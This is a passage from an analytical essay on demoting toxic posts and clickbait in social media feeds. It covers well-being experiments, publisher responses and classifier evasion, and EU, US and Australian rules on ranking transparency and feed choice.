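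The much larger Prosocial Ranking Challenge found no effect on well-being over six months, and one of its five rankings moved toxic posts down without hiding any. This is reassuring, but the result pools all five rankings. If only the one that demoted toxic posts had done harm, and by the full 0.15 SD, the average would have shifted by about 0.03 SD, which the trial might have missed. Stray and colleagues also used the WHO-5, which asks how often people have felt cheerful, calm or rested, and may pick up different changes than a list of symptoms would.

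Given these results, hiding toxic posts quite possibly harms viewers slightly, but demoting them is unlikely to cause a large harm. A platform shouldn't advertise demoting toxic posts as good for viewers' mental health. It could check the effect by adding the anxiety, depression and full loneliness scales to a test of demotion on phones and computers. If participants also completed the scales before the change, about 2,300 people per group would be enough to detect an effect of 0.05 SD.

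### Letting people choose between two feeds

Even a perfect symptom scale would not measure which feed users prefer on reflection. A user might feel slightly more anxious with an unfiltered feed and still want it, because it keeps them in touch with a difficult brother. The most direct way to find out is to let people use each feed for a while and then choose between them.

The 2022 toxicity experiment came close to this. At the end, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues asked participants what they would pay, or would need to be paid, to use the extension for another month. Neither the answers nor the well-being of people who had used the filter differed statistically from those of the control group. Only about half of the participants answered, and the researchers say the result isn't definitive. Each person also saw only one version of the feed during the six weeks, and the hiding began without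 notice. The 2026 experiment was meant to include a related exercise, in which people would say how much they would need to be paid to temporarily deactivate their accounts, but the researchers dropped it. In the study of value-based feeds described earlier, people did see two versions of their own feed side by side, but the researchers mainly tested whether participants could tell the versions apart.

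A fuller test of demotion could run as follows.

1. **Give everyone both feeds.** Each person spends three months with the ordinary feed and three with the demoting one, under neutral names such as "Blue" and "Green". A random half start with each. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that people take about three months to adjust to a new ranking.
2. **Ask for a first choice.** Participants pick a feed before anyone explains the difference.
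3. **Explain.** The platform describes what each feed does and shows each person some of the posts it moved down for them, including posts by friends. A supporter of each feed checks the description.
4. **Ask again, with consequences.** Participants get the feed they choose for the next three months and can switch at any time.
5. **Return to the question.** At the end of those months, everyone has to choose once more.

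If the form at the fourth step preselects a feed, some people may keep it out of inertia. The platform can measure this by varying which feed is preselected. Suppose 70% of people end up with the demoting feed when it is preselected, and 55% when the ordinary feed is. If nobody chooses a feed merely to defy the form, 55% want the demoting feed, 30% want the ordinary one, and 15% accept whichever is preselected. Among the 85% with a preference, about 65% favour demotion. The test doesn't show what the other 15% would want if they thought about it.

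Comparing users' choices before and after they read the explanation helps detect answers they give because they sound respectable. If support for demotion rises from 50% to 70% once people read that the feed is "less toxic", the label may account for much of the increase, although some people may have learned something that changed their minds. Showing people real posts should help separate the two effects, because they can then see that a "less toxic" feed might demote, for example, a joke from their sister.

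Other weaknesses are harder to fix. It is hard to keep people in a study for nine months, and those who stay may be unusually patient or attached to the platform. News also changes with the seasons, so a calm spring could make whichever feed came second look better. Starting half the people on each feed evens this out on average, but it doesn't help any one person compare the two. The first feed can also affect what people see in the second, as on X, where people kept following accounts that the algorithm had introduced. Finally, a user's informed choice doesn't show how the posts affect the people they attack.

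People may also fail to notice how a feed affects them. In the 2026 experiment, participants whose feeds no longer showed toxic posts were no more likely than the others to report a change in their social media experience, though their symptoms had risen on average. If that finding is right, someone could use both feeds for months and then choose between them without knowing which had made them more anxious. The platform could tell participants the average result for each feed before they choose, but an average may not describe them. It could instead show each person their own symptom scores from both periods, but those scores vary for many reasons, so a difference between the two periods would often be due to chance.

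## How publishers and users respond to demotion

A platform usually tests demotion on a small random share of its users, which gives publishers almost no reason to react. Suppose 1% of users get a feed in which a clickbait site loses half its views. The site loses 0.5% of its views overall, probably doesn't notice, and keeps writing the same headlines. If the platform then demotes clickbait for everyone, the site loses half its views. It might hire reporters, reword its headlines or close. The platform can't predict which from the test, because users with and without demotion were choosing from the same supply of posts.

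Cunningham and colleagues point out this limit in companies' long tests of chronological feeds, which measured effects on viewers but not on the people who post. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that misinformation research has the same gap. He treats engagement ranking as a "selection environment". It rewards some messages, people who post learn which ones spread, and the supply of information gradually changes for everybody. Ranking could therefore have a serious effect on supply even if its effects on individual beliefs are small or mixed. In the 2020 chronological-feed experiment, for instance, both groups read posts by publishers who had spent years learning what Facebook rewarded. The political scientist Kevin Munger goes further and calls audience feedback on producers "by far the largest effect".

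Both are arguments about what experiments leave out, so their force depends on how much publishers really do respond.

### When clickbait stops paying

In an invented example, an hour of work on clickbait earns a publisher 150 views, and an hour of careful reporting earns 60. The platform demotes the clickbait it detects. If views fall in proportion to the ranking score, clickbait now earns:

Views per hour = 150 × (1 − strength × detection rate)

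This equals 60 when strength times detection rate reaches 0.6. At a strength of 0.8, the classifier must catch 75% of clickbait for reporting to do as well as clickbait.

| Strength | 50% detected | 75% detected | 100% detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 113 | 94 | 75 |
| 0.8 | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| 1 | 75 | 38 | 0 |

At a demotion strength of 0.5, clickbait stays more profitable than careful reporting even if the classifier catches all of it. Viewers see less clickbait, but the publisher has no reason to change. False alarms slightly raise the share of clickbait the platform must catch to make reporting as profitable. At a strength of 0.8, if the classifier also flags 10% of careful reports, reporting earns about 55 views per hour and the platform must catch 79% of clickbait.

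AI raises the demotion needed much more. If a publisher can use AI to produce ten times as many clickbait posts per hour, and each gets as many views as before, clickbait gets 1,500 views per hour. Strength times detection rate must then reach 0.96, so a strength of 0.8 is too low even with perfect detection. Readers' attention is limited, so the real increase in views would be smaller. But AI probably speeds up writing teasing headlines more than phoning witnesses, so demotion has to offset a larger difference in views per hour.

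### A model of clickbait and quality

A publisher can also put a teasing headline on a careful report. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who choose how much of each to supply. In their simplest example:

1. Each creator makes one item with quality q and an amount g of "gaming tricks", such as sensational wording. It costs q + γg to make, where γ is below 1, so tricks are cheaper than quality.
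2. The platform recommends the item with the highest engagement, q + g, among those the reader is willing to consume.
3. The reader gets q − g/t + α from it. Here t is the reader's tolerance for tricks and α is the value of an item nobody put any effort into. The reader refuses anything worth less than zero.
4. The creator whose item is recommended earns 1, and every creator pays their own costs.

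Competition makes creators increase quality and tricks together, so the most substantial articles also have the most sensational headlines. Creators can win more easily with tricks than with quality, but too many tricks drive the reader away unless the creator adds quality to compensate. If t and α are both 1, an item with 1.5 units of tricks needs at least 0.5 units of quality, and one with 2 units of tricks needs at least 1.

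More surprisingly, average quality can fall when tricks take more effort. The table applies the model to two creators, again with t and α set to 1.

| Cost of tricks (γ) | Highest quality offered | Average quality the reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.14 |

A recommendation is worth 1 to a creator, so no creator spends more than 1. If tricks are free, creators spend their whole budget on quality. If tricks cost half as much as quality, creators still need them to win, and the creator of the top item spends two thirds of the budget on them. Immorlica and her co-authors conclude that a platform might improve quality by publishing its ranking formula, since creators would waste less effort working out how to game it.

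This doesn't count against demotion, because demotion lowers the reward for tricks without making them harder to use. If a platform could remove everything that tricks add to the score, it would rank by quality, and the reader in this example would get an average of 0.67 in both rows.

In the model, engagement ranking can also leave readers worse off than random recommendations. When tricks take no effort, creators add them until the item is worth nothing to the reader. Under random ranking, creators add neither tricks nor quality, and the reader gets a plain item worth 1. This result holds when all readers are alike and even a plain item has some value. With two kinds of reader, either ranking can be better for readers.

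The model's main weakness is its assumption that readers know what an item is worth before they consume it. Clickbait works largely because they don't, and a creator who can fool people has less need to add quality. Immorlica and colleagues looked for the predicted link between tricks and quality in survey data on tweets, using the tweet author's anger as a proxy for tricks and the number of likes for quality. The correlation was weak but positive, at 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. But likes are a form of engagement, so this may only mean that angry tweets get more likes.

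### Facebook's 2018 change

The best-documented case of publishers responding to a ranking followed Facebook's 2018 shift to "meaningful social interactions". Zuckerberg presented the shift as a way to strengthen ties between friends and improve well-being. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found in internal documents that the company was also responding to a fall in comments, likes and reshares through 2017. Its point system gave a like 1 point and a significant comment 30, so a post that drew 100 long, argumentative comments counted as much as one with 3,000 likes.

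That autumn, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that its most divisive work was going viral while its self-care articles and animal posts struggled. One post about things white people say drew 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from political parties. Spanish parties said they tried to avoid harsh attacks, but "you use what works". One Polish party estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80%.

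These sources had reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party that runs attack posts has an incentive to say an algorithm made it do so. An independent analysis of Polish parties, in a Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2021), found that negative posts were more likely to get large numbers of shares after 2018, but the evidence that parties responded by becoming more negative is mixed. The opposition party Civic Platform had already turned more negative in 2015, when it lost power, and the governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018. The analysis covered only official pages, and much of the fighting happens elsewhere.

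### Separating ranking from everything else

If publishers change what they supply, the change should appear in counts of their posts before any ranking. Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, collected 193 million posts from a sample of the public pages and groups that 1,115 Americans followed. The political share of these posts rose by 15.5% in the year after the 2018 change, and by 22.1% by the fourth year. The number of political posts barely changed, so the share rose because the number of non-political posts fell. If 18% of posts had been political before the change, a 15.5% rise in that share would mean that non-political posts fell by about 16%.

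The paper counted all published posts, whether or not anyone saw them, so this looks more like pages posting less after they lost reach. The paper describes it as Facebook filtering out non-political content. If pages did post less because they lost reach, the 2018 change made Facebook more political partly by discouraging people who posted about non-political topics such as recipes and football.

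The response to Facebook's 2021 demotion of political posts was much smaller. Zaman and colleagues estimate that the number of political posts fell by only 0.4% to 0.6%, with no significant change in their share. Yet *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* reports that news did become less visible. Demotion can evidently reduce what people see without greatly reducing what publishers post, perhaps because posting takes little effort and news organisations have to cover politics anyway.

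Both sets of estimates compare trends before and after a date, so they could also reflect elections, the pandemic and other product changes in the same years. UOC's *A study confirms the increase in ideological polarization* describes a study of 6 million news links that also found more polarized and lower-quality news around Facebook's 2018 and 2020 weight changes. The researchers say they can't establish that the changes caused it.

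Petrova's *Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds* reports on research led by Michael Kistner into 14 years of messages from members of Congress. Their language became more partisan on Twitter and Facebook, but also in their email newsletters, which no feed ranks. The trend is therefore unlikely to come from ranking alone, although politicians may have carried habits from one channel to the other.

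Some producers also resist the incentive. *Does User Engagement Shape Congressional Candidates’ Issue Agendas on Twitter?* (Ramaswamy and Bailey, 2026) analysed 3.4 million tweets by US candidates. Tweets on divisive subjects such as guns and abortion got far more engagement than tweets on the economy or health care, but candidates mostly kept to the issues voters cared about. Even those who gained most from divisive subjects were no more likely to raise them. The researchers found diminishing returns to divisive tweets, and suggest that candidates also have to answer to voters. Sites that depend on clicks do not have that second constraint. The study measured subjects, not tone, so a candidate could have discussed health care more angrily without affecting the result.

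### Getting round the classifier

Publishers can also keep the clickbait and change whatever the classifier detects. "You won't believe this laptop setting" becomes "The laptop setting experts recommend", which still doesn't name the setting. In the break-even example, if rewording cuts the detection rate from 75% to 50%, clickbait again earns 90 views per hour, more than reporting does.

When a clickbait classifier flags fewer headlines, publishers may be writing less clickbait or may have learned to avoid detection. The platform can find out which by having raters judge a random sample of headlines from each period. Suppose the classifier flags 8% of headlines in January and 4% in July. If the raters find that clickbait has also halved, publishers have improved. If they find as much as before, publishers have learned to avoid detection, and the platform needs to retrain the classifier on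 the headlines it missed. Reader surveys are harder to manipulate than the classifier, because a publisher can reword a headline in seconds but has to write a better article to get more readers to say it was worth their time.

Other publishers stay just inside the rules. The head of social media for Confederation, a far-right Polish party, said the party stays close to the "border" of what hate-speech moderators allow. Zuckerberg's rising penalty for borderline posts was meant to remove the incentive to do this.

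Publishers can also copy popular posts, which takes even less effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Facebook that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran many of the most popular American pages and groups for Black, Christian and Native American users. Their main tactic was to repost material that had already drawn high engagement. A business has since grown up around short clips cut from longer videos. According to Digiday's *The clipping economy is changing as platforms crack down*, brands typically pay $1 to $4 per thousand verified views, and TikTok and YouTube now act against mass reposting. Clipping companies say their editors transform the material, as platforms' originality rules require. To see whether the rules have improved anything, a platform would have to check whether clips have become more original or just different enough to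 avoid being matched to existing videos.

### Reporting a rival's posts

Users can report a post to get it demoted, and organised groups can do so even if it breaks no rule. As of August 2026, X's ranking weights were −234 for a report and 0.5 for a like. Raising a post's predicted chance of a report from 0.1% to 1% would therefore lower its score by about 2.1 points, slightly more than four times what a certain like would add. If a reporting campaign led the model to predict more reports on a journalist's posts, it could push them far down users' feeds.

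The caps and trust scores mentioned earlier defend against this. A trust score might weight each person's reports by the share of their past reports that moderators upheld. Suppose 500 campaigners, with a score of 0.02 each, report an accurate article, while 40 ordinary readers, with a score of 0.5 each, report a threat. The campaigners' reports count as 10 and the readers' as 20.

A coordinated reporting campaign tends to appear as a burst of reports from accounts that often act together. Many of these accounts opened the post from an outside link and never saw it in their feeds. Moderators uphold few of the reports, and randomly surveyed readers don't share the complaint. But members of a minority who warn each other about an abusive account can produce the same kind of burst. A platform that automatically discounts coordinated reports would fail to protect these users, so it should have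 a person review such bursts before deciding how much weight to give them.

### Do creators improve when quality pays?

There is much less evidence that rewarding better content gets creators to make it. Users who saw fewer toxic posts did write less toxic ones themselves. Creators also adapt to metrics, but they often change format more than substance. In The Wayfinder's *The Algorithm Is Your Asshole Boyfriend* (2026), a disinformation researcher says she tried moving captions, split screens and weekend reaction videos, among other things, to be seen. She refused to post unsupported claims or clickbait, and a video that took hours to make got 788 views. The opening lines that AI tools suggested to her were "almost uniformly inaccurate and incendiary".

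AI may also help creators learn faster which kinds of posts spread. Vicente, in *Why do our algorithms want to talk to us?* (2026), describes an assistant in Instagram's Edits app that shows people what is trending and suggests what to make next, and worries that it will make posts more alike. If such assistants recommend whatever gets engagement, they will spread clickbait techniques faster than publishers could. The same tool could instead show creators which of their posts readers found worthwhile.

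A single platform has limited influence over creators who post everywhere. In Digiday's *How political creators are juggling platforms to find the three Rs* (2026), one creator says his 450 million monthly Instagram views earn him nothing, and that the platforms that do pay provide about 1% of his income. Another advises making videos for YouTube first and posting clips on every other service. A creator who works this way will follow the rules of the platform that matters most to them, and may not change a video because another platform demotes it.

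A platform could test the effect on the supply of clickbait directly by randomly choosing publishers instead of users. For example, it could demote clickbait from a random half of 2,000 sites for every user, then after six months ask people to rate headlines from all the sites without knowing which had been demoted. But the other sites would pick up some of the lost views, so their clickbait would be more profitable than before and the test would overstate the effect of demotion. Changing the ranking for whole languages or countries would reduce this problem but leave only a few dozen cases to compare.

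## Who decides what is demoted, and how the decision is checked

A website whose views halve overnight usually can't tell whether the platform has demoted it or readers have lost interest. Critics object to this secrecy. Many also argue that demotion favours one political side, or that it replaces the user's judgement with the platform's.

### Demotion is hard to see

When a platform removes a post, the author can see this and complain. A demoted post looks the same to its author, so if the platform demoted it by mistake, people outside the company may never find out. Users call undisclosed demotion "shadow banning".

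People can define demotion even though defenders are right that every ranking puts some posts above others, so no post has a natural position to fall from. The legal scholar Leerssen (2023) treats demotion as an adjustment to an engagement-based score after the system has calculated it. In the earlier example, the clickbait penalty cut the teasing headline's score from 0.30 to 0.20. The platform can record both numbers and tell the author about the difference.

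Leerssen accepts that this definition misses other uses of ranking power. A platform that lowered the weight on clicks for everyone would also push the headline down, without making any decision about that post. Facebook did something similar when it stopped counting predicted comments and shares on political posts. Notices to individual authors won't reveal such changes, so the platform has to publish the ranking rule.

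### Does demotion favour one side?

People who suspect political bias often cite the fact that a platform demotes one side's posts more, which could result from a biased classifier or from a real difference in what the two sides post. In this invented example, the classifier performs the same for both sides, catching 80% of misleading posts and wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

| Out of 10,000 posts from each side | Side 1 | Side 2 |
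|---|---|---|
| Misleading posts | 200 | 600 |
| Misleading posts demoted | 160 | 480 |
| Honest posts demoted | 98 | 94 |
| Share of all posts demoted | 2.6% | 5.7% |

The platform demotes Side 2's posts more than twice as often, but an honest post is equally likely to be penalized on either side. To make the totals equal, the platform would have to ignore some of Side 2's misleading posts or demote more of Side 1's honest ones. A better test of bias is therefore to compare error rates between the sides, using raters from both to judge the posts.

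However, equal error rates don't prove that the rule is fair. A platform might demote misleading claims about vaccines but not about nuclear power. Even with a perfect classifier, that choice could burden one political side more than the other. Choosing which categories to penalise is partly a political judgement, and the platform has to defend it with evidence of harm.

### When the user disagrees

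The complaint about the platform's judgement is strongest when a user has thought about what they want and the platform demotes it anyway. The obvious remedy is to let users turn demotion off, but the choices lawmakers have required so far don't necessarily include this option. EU law requires the largest platforms to offer a feed without profiling, one that doesn't use personal data to predict what the user wants. A clickbait or toxicity score is the same for every viewer, so a platform could still use it to demote posts in that feed.

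A user who wants clickbait ranked normally would need a separate switch that works. Stray and colleagues point out that feeling in control is different from having control. An outsider can check whether the switch works by using it and measuring how much the feed changes.

### Four possible authorities

| Who decides | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Has the data and can act within hours | Earns money from the outcome, and users can't vote it out |
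| The individual user | Knows their own wishes best | Rarely uses controls, and can't consent for people whom a post harms |
| A representative panel | Can hear evidence and weigh the interests of everyone affected | Has power only if the company or the law grants it |
| The law | Can bind the company and give people enforceable rights | Moves slowly, and a government can use it against critics |

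Organisers of a representative panel choose people at random, as for a jury, balance the group for age, region and politics, and give members time to question experts before they make recommendations. An expert workshop, by contrast, can spot issues that the public would miss. When Stray and colleagues drew up their list of values for recommender systems, 29 workshop participants described their backgrounds: 14 worked in civil society, eight in industry and seven in universities. Almost all the participants lived in the United States, so the group can't represent users worldwide.

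In 2022 Meta and Stanford University ran a much larger exercise, in which more than 6,000 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality. Meta chose the subject and didn't have to follow the advice.

Small panels can also leave out minorities. A random panel of 100 people has a 13% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the population. A panel on abuse should therefore recruit extra people from the groups that abusers target most.

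Each authority suits a different part of the job. Engineers are best placed to build the classifier, but a panel could decide how strong the penalty is, because that is a value judgement. Users could opt out of demotions meant only for their own benefit. The law could guarantee notice and appeal without specifying which lawful opinions platforms should rank higher.

### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes close to this last role. It mostly regulates how platforms make and explain decisions, and puts extra duties on "very large" platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

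| Article | What the platform must do | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Tell users when it restricts the visibility of their posts, and give reasons | Platforms generally |
| 24(5) | Send those reasons, without personal data, to a public database | Most platforms |
| 25 | Avoid designs that deceive or manipulate users | Most platforms |
| 27 | Explain the main ranking criteria and make any choice of ranking easy to reach | Most platforms |
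| 34 and 35 | Assess the risks that its systems create, including its recommender, and reduce them | Very large platforms |
| 38 | Offer a recommender option without profiling | Very large platforms |

The text from the Council of the European Union requires platforms to describe the most significant criteria and give reasons for their relative importance, but it doesn't require numerical weights. A platform could write that comments count more than likes because commenting takes more effort, without revealing whether they count twice or thirty times as much.

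Article 17 explicitly mentions demotion, as the wording in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* shows. The platform must give its reasons by the time the restriction starts, regardless of why or how the restriction was imposed. The main exception is deceptive high-volume commercial content, which includes much spam.

This duty suits a fixed cut better than a proportional penalty. In the earlier comparison, the solid report lost 5% of its score because the classifier gave it a 10% chance of being clickbait. If every such reduction required a notice, almost every author would get one, and most would soon stop reading them. *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024) suggests that judges might one day exempt the least significant measures, but the act currently has no such general exception.

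The case concerned Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic. In 2023 he criticised an EU proposal on detecting child abuse material, and X's automated systems wrongly restricted his account. Other users told him they could no longer find his account through search suggestions. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X should have explained the restriction without waiting for him to ask. He received $1.87, the share of his subscription fee he had claimed.

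A Belgian court made a larger award under data-protection law, granting a member of the European Parliament more than €27,000 over an undisclosed restriction by Meta. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court noted that Meta had restricted his personal accounts but not his paid advertising accounts. This gave the impression that Meta imposed only penalties that cost it nothing.

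Mekić's supporters could search for his name and see that something was wrong. Demotion in other people's feeds is harder to test for, and Leerssen expects users to struggle to prove it in court. Regulators and auditors with access to the platform's data will have to find most of these cases.

Techdirt's *DSA Ruling* (2024) objects that the notice rule makes platforms explain themselves to trolls. Leerssen also warns that notices cost money and may help spammers avoid detection, but he considers these concerns mostly theoretical while platforms so often fail to give any notice. A platform can limit the risk of evasion by naming the rule and the post without revealing which words triggered the classifier.

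### EU enforcement up to late 2026

A private lawsuit has produced some of the clearest results on feed choice. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram returned users to a profiled feed whenever they reopened the app. In October 2025 a court ordered Meta to remember users' choices in the Netherlands and make the option easier to find. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that Meta said the changes would take at least six to twelve months but made them for most users in about three.

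The lower court had set a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal raised the limit to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days. The appeal court didn't re-examine whether Meta had broken the DSA, because Meta had withdrawn that part of its appeal and planned to argue it in a full trial. Meta has also appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court.

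The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against very large platforms, has examined ranking more closely. On 6 November 2026, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, it objected to "rabbit holes", in which watching a few videos about sadness or body image leads to many more. A single video may break no rule and do little harm, so a classifier that judges each video separately would miss the problem.

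The Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* reports that the European Commission thinks TikTok gives viewing time more weight than users' requests to see less of something. The Commission suggests, among other changes, that TikTok rely more on those requests and stop using viewing time as a signal. TikTok can still respond. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine the company up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

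On 30 November, the European Commission made Meta's promises about complaints legally binding (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Meta has four months to carry them out. People who appeal against a removal or demotion will be able to explain why and attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. A separate investigation into the visibility of political content continues.

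Fines under the DSA remain rare. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* counts 20 preliminary findings but fines against only three companies. X was fined €120 million, and the online retailers Temu and AliExpress were fined larger sums. X's fine concerned its paid check marks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, so it set no precedent on demotion.

### The United States

American law gives platforms much more freedom to choose their own ranking. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws restricting large platforms' ability to moderate posts, including their ability to make posts less visible. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts without finally deciding whether either law could stand, because those courts had not considered everything the laws might cover.

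The majority did say that a platform makes protected expressive choices when it selects and orders posts for a feed according to its own content standards, and that a state can't override those choices to create what it considers a better balance of opinions. It left open whether the same protection covers a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. A platform that demotes clickbait under a written policy may therefore have a stronger constitutional defence than one that ranks purely by predicted clicks.

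The state laws also required platforms to explain individual moderation decisions. The Court told the lower courts to consider whether this requirement would unduly burden the platforms' expression, so it is unclear whether an American version of Article 17 would survive a court challenge.

In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against federal involvement in censorship, which applies to officials and not to platforms' own choices. The following month, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked the public for examples of "tech censorship", including shadow banning. If a platform promises equal treatment but secretly doesn't provide it, the FTC could treat that as deceiving consumers without claiming power to choose the ranking. But if the FTC mainly pursued complaints from one political side, platforms would have a reason to favour that side.

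The dispute extends to Europe. In December 2025 the State Department barred five people from entering the United States, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the DSA. It accused them of pressing American platforms to censor speech.

### Australia's choice of default feed

Australia's parliament passed its Digital Duty of Care law on 25 November 2026. Biometric Update's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue* reports final votes of 36 to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House of Representatives. The "My Feed, My Way" part of the law concerns what people see when they open a social media app.

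The Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026) says platforms will have to notify new and existing users and let them choose whether their default feed keeps personalised recommendations or shows posts from the accounts they follow. Khaama Press' *Australia Passes Digital Duty of Care Law for Tech Giants* reports that the choice will be open to people over 16.

Australia's online safety law doesn't require chronological defaults, although Hutchinson (2026) described the plan that way in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* According to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026), the option offered to users determines which accounts supply the posts, but not their order. A platform might still rank those posts by predicted engagement. The government has announced a 12-month transition for the wider law and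 is still consulting on which services must offer the choice and how the controls will work.

The effect on harmful content will depend partly on how many people switch. Experts quoted in The Straits Times' *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* doubted that many would, and most of the experts would have preferred recommendations to stay off until users asked for them. If 10% of users switched and saw 40% less harmful content, total exposure would fall by only 4%, assuming they had previously seen as much of it as everyone else.

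A fall of 40% is far from certain, because Facebook's chronological feed in 2020 showed people fewer uncivil posts but more posts from untrustworthy sources. People may also see less of everything if they spend less time on the app. Australia could measure the effect by having platforms send the notification to randomly chosen groups a few months apart and comparing what the groups see.

The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the wider law "a blank check for political censorship". This objection is stronger against the duty to prevent harm than against the choice of feed. Companies can be fined A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, so they may restrict lawful posts to be safe. Letting users choose whose posts they see gives companies much less reason to do that.

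### A checklist for an outside auditor

The DSA requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. An auditor could use these six checks on a demotion system anywhere.

1. **Written definition.** Give two outsiders the published definition and the same 200 posts. If they often disagree, the definition is too vague. Check too that the instructions for raters and language models match it.
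2. **Error rates by group and language.** Have people rate random samples of flagged and unflagged posts. About 400 flagged posts are enough to estimate the share of wrong flags to within five percentage points. Each language or group needs its own sample, so covering all 24 official EU languages takes about 9,600 posts.
3. **Strength.** Compare each post's score before and after the penalty, then measure how many views it lost.
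4. **Long-run holdout.** Ask for a random group of users who go without the demotion for at least three months, with outcomes that the platform names in advance.
5. **Appeals.** Check that authors receive notice, and recheck a random sample of penalties that nobody appealed. If a platform wrongly demotes 1,000 posts out of 10,000 and only 20 authors appeal successfully, it can report that it reversed 0.2% of its decisions when 10% were wrong.
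6. **Published results.** Ask for the effect on what users saw, including results that embarrass the company.

TikTok's 2025 risk report would fail the last check. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) notes that TikTok says it avoids showing too many similar videos in a row but doesn't say how many is too many. As evidence, TikTok cites its removals of rule-breaking videos, which can't show whether users still get long runs of similar videos that the rules allow. TikTok also reports how many people use its controls, but not whether the controls change their feeds.

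X and Meta each publish part of what an auditor needs.

| Item | X | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Written definition | Some labels appear in public code, but X withholds the systems that predict rule-breaking | Lists the types of content it demotes |
| Error rates | EU law requires accuracy figures for automated moderation by language, but not by political side or dialect | The same |
| Strength | Publishes many weights and multipliers, with gaps | Describes its signals in general terms, without weights |
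| Long-run holdout | Known results cover the whole ranking, not demotion alone | Facebook's results on demotion came from leaks and a journalist's book |
| Appeals | EU users have a right to reasons and a complaint process | The same, with the new commitments due by the end of March 2027 |
| Published results | Must send reasons for EU decisions to the public database | The same |

Outsiders can't confirm that the code X has published is the code it runs. An auditor with access to the company's records could take a random sample of real requests, run them through the public code, and compare the resulting order with the one users saw.
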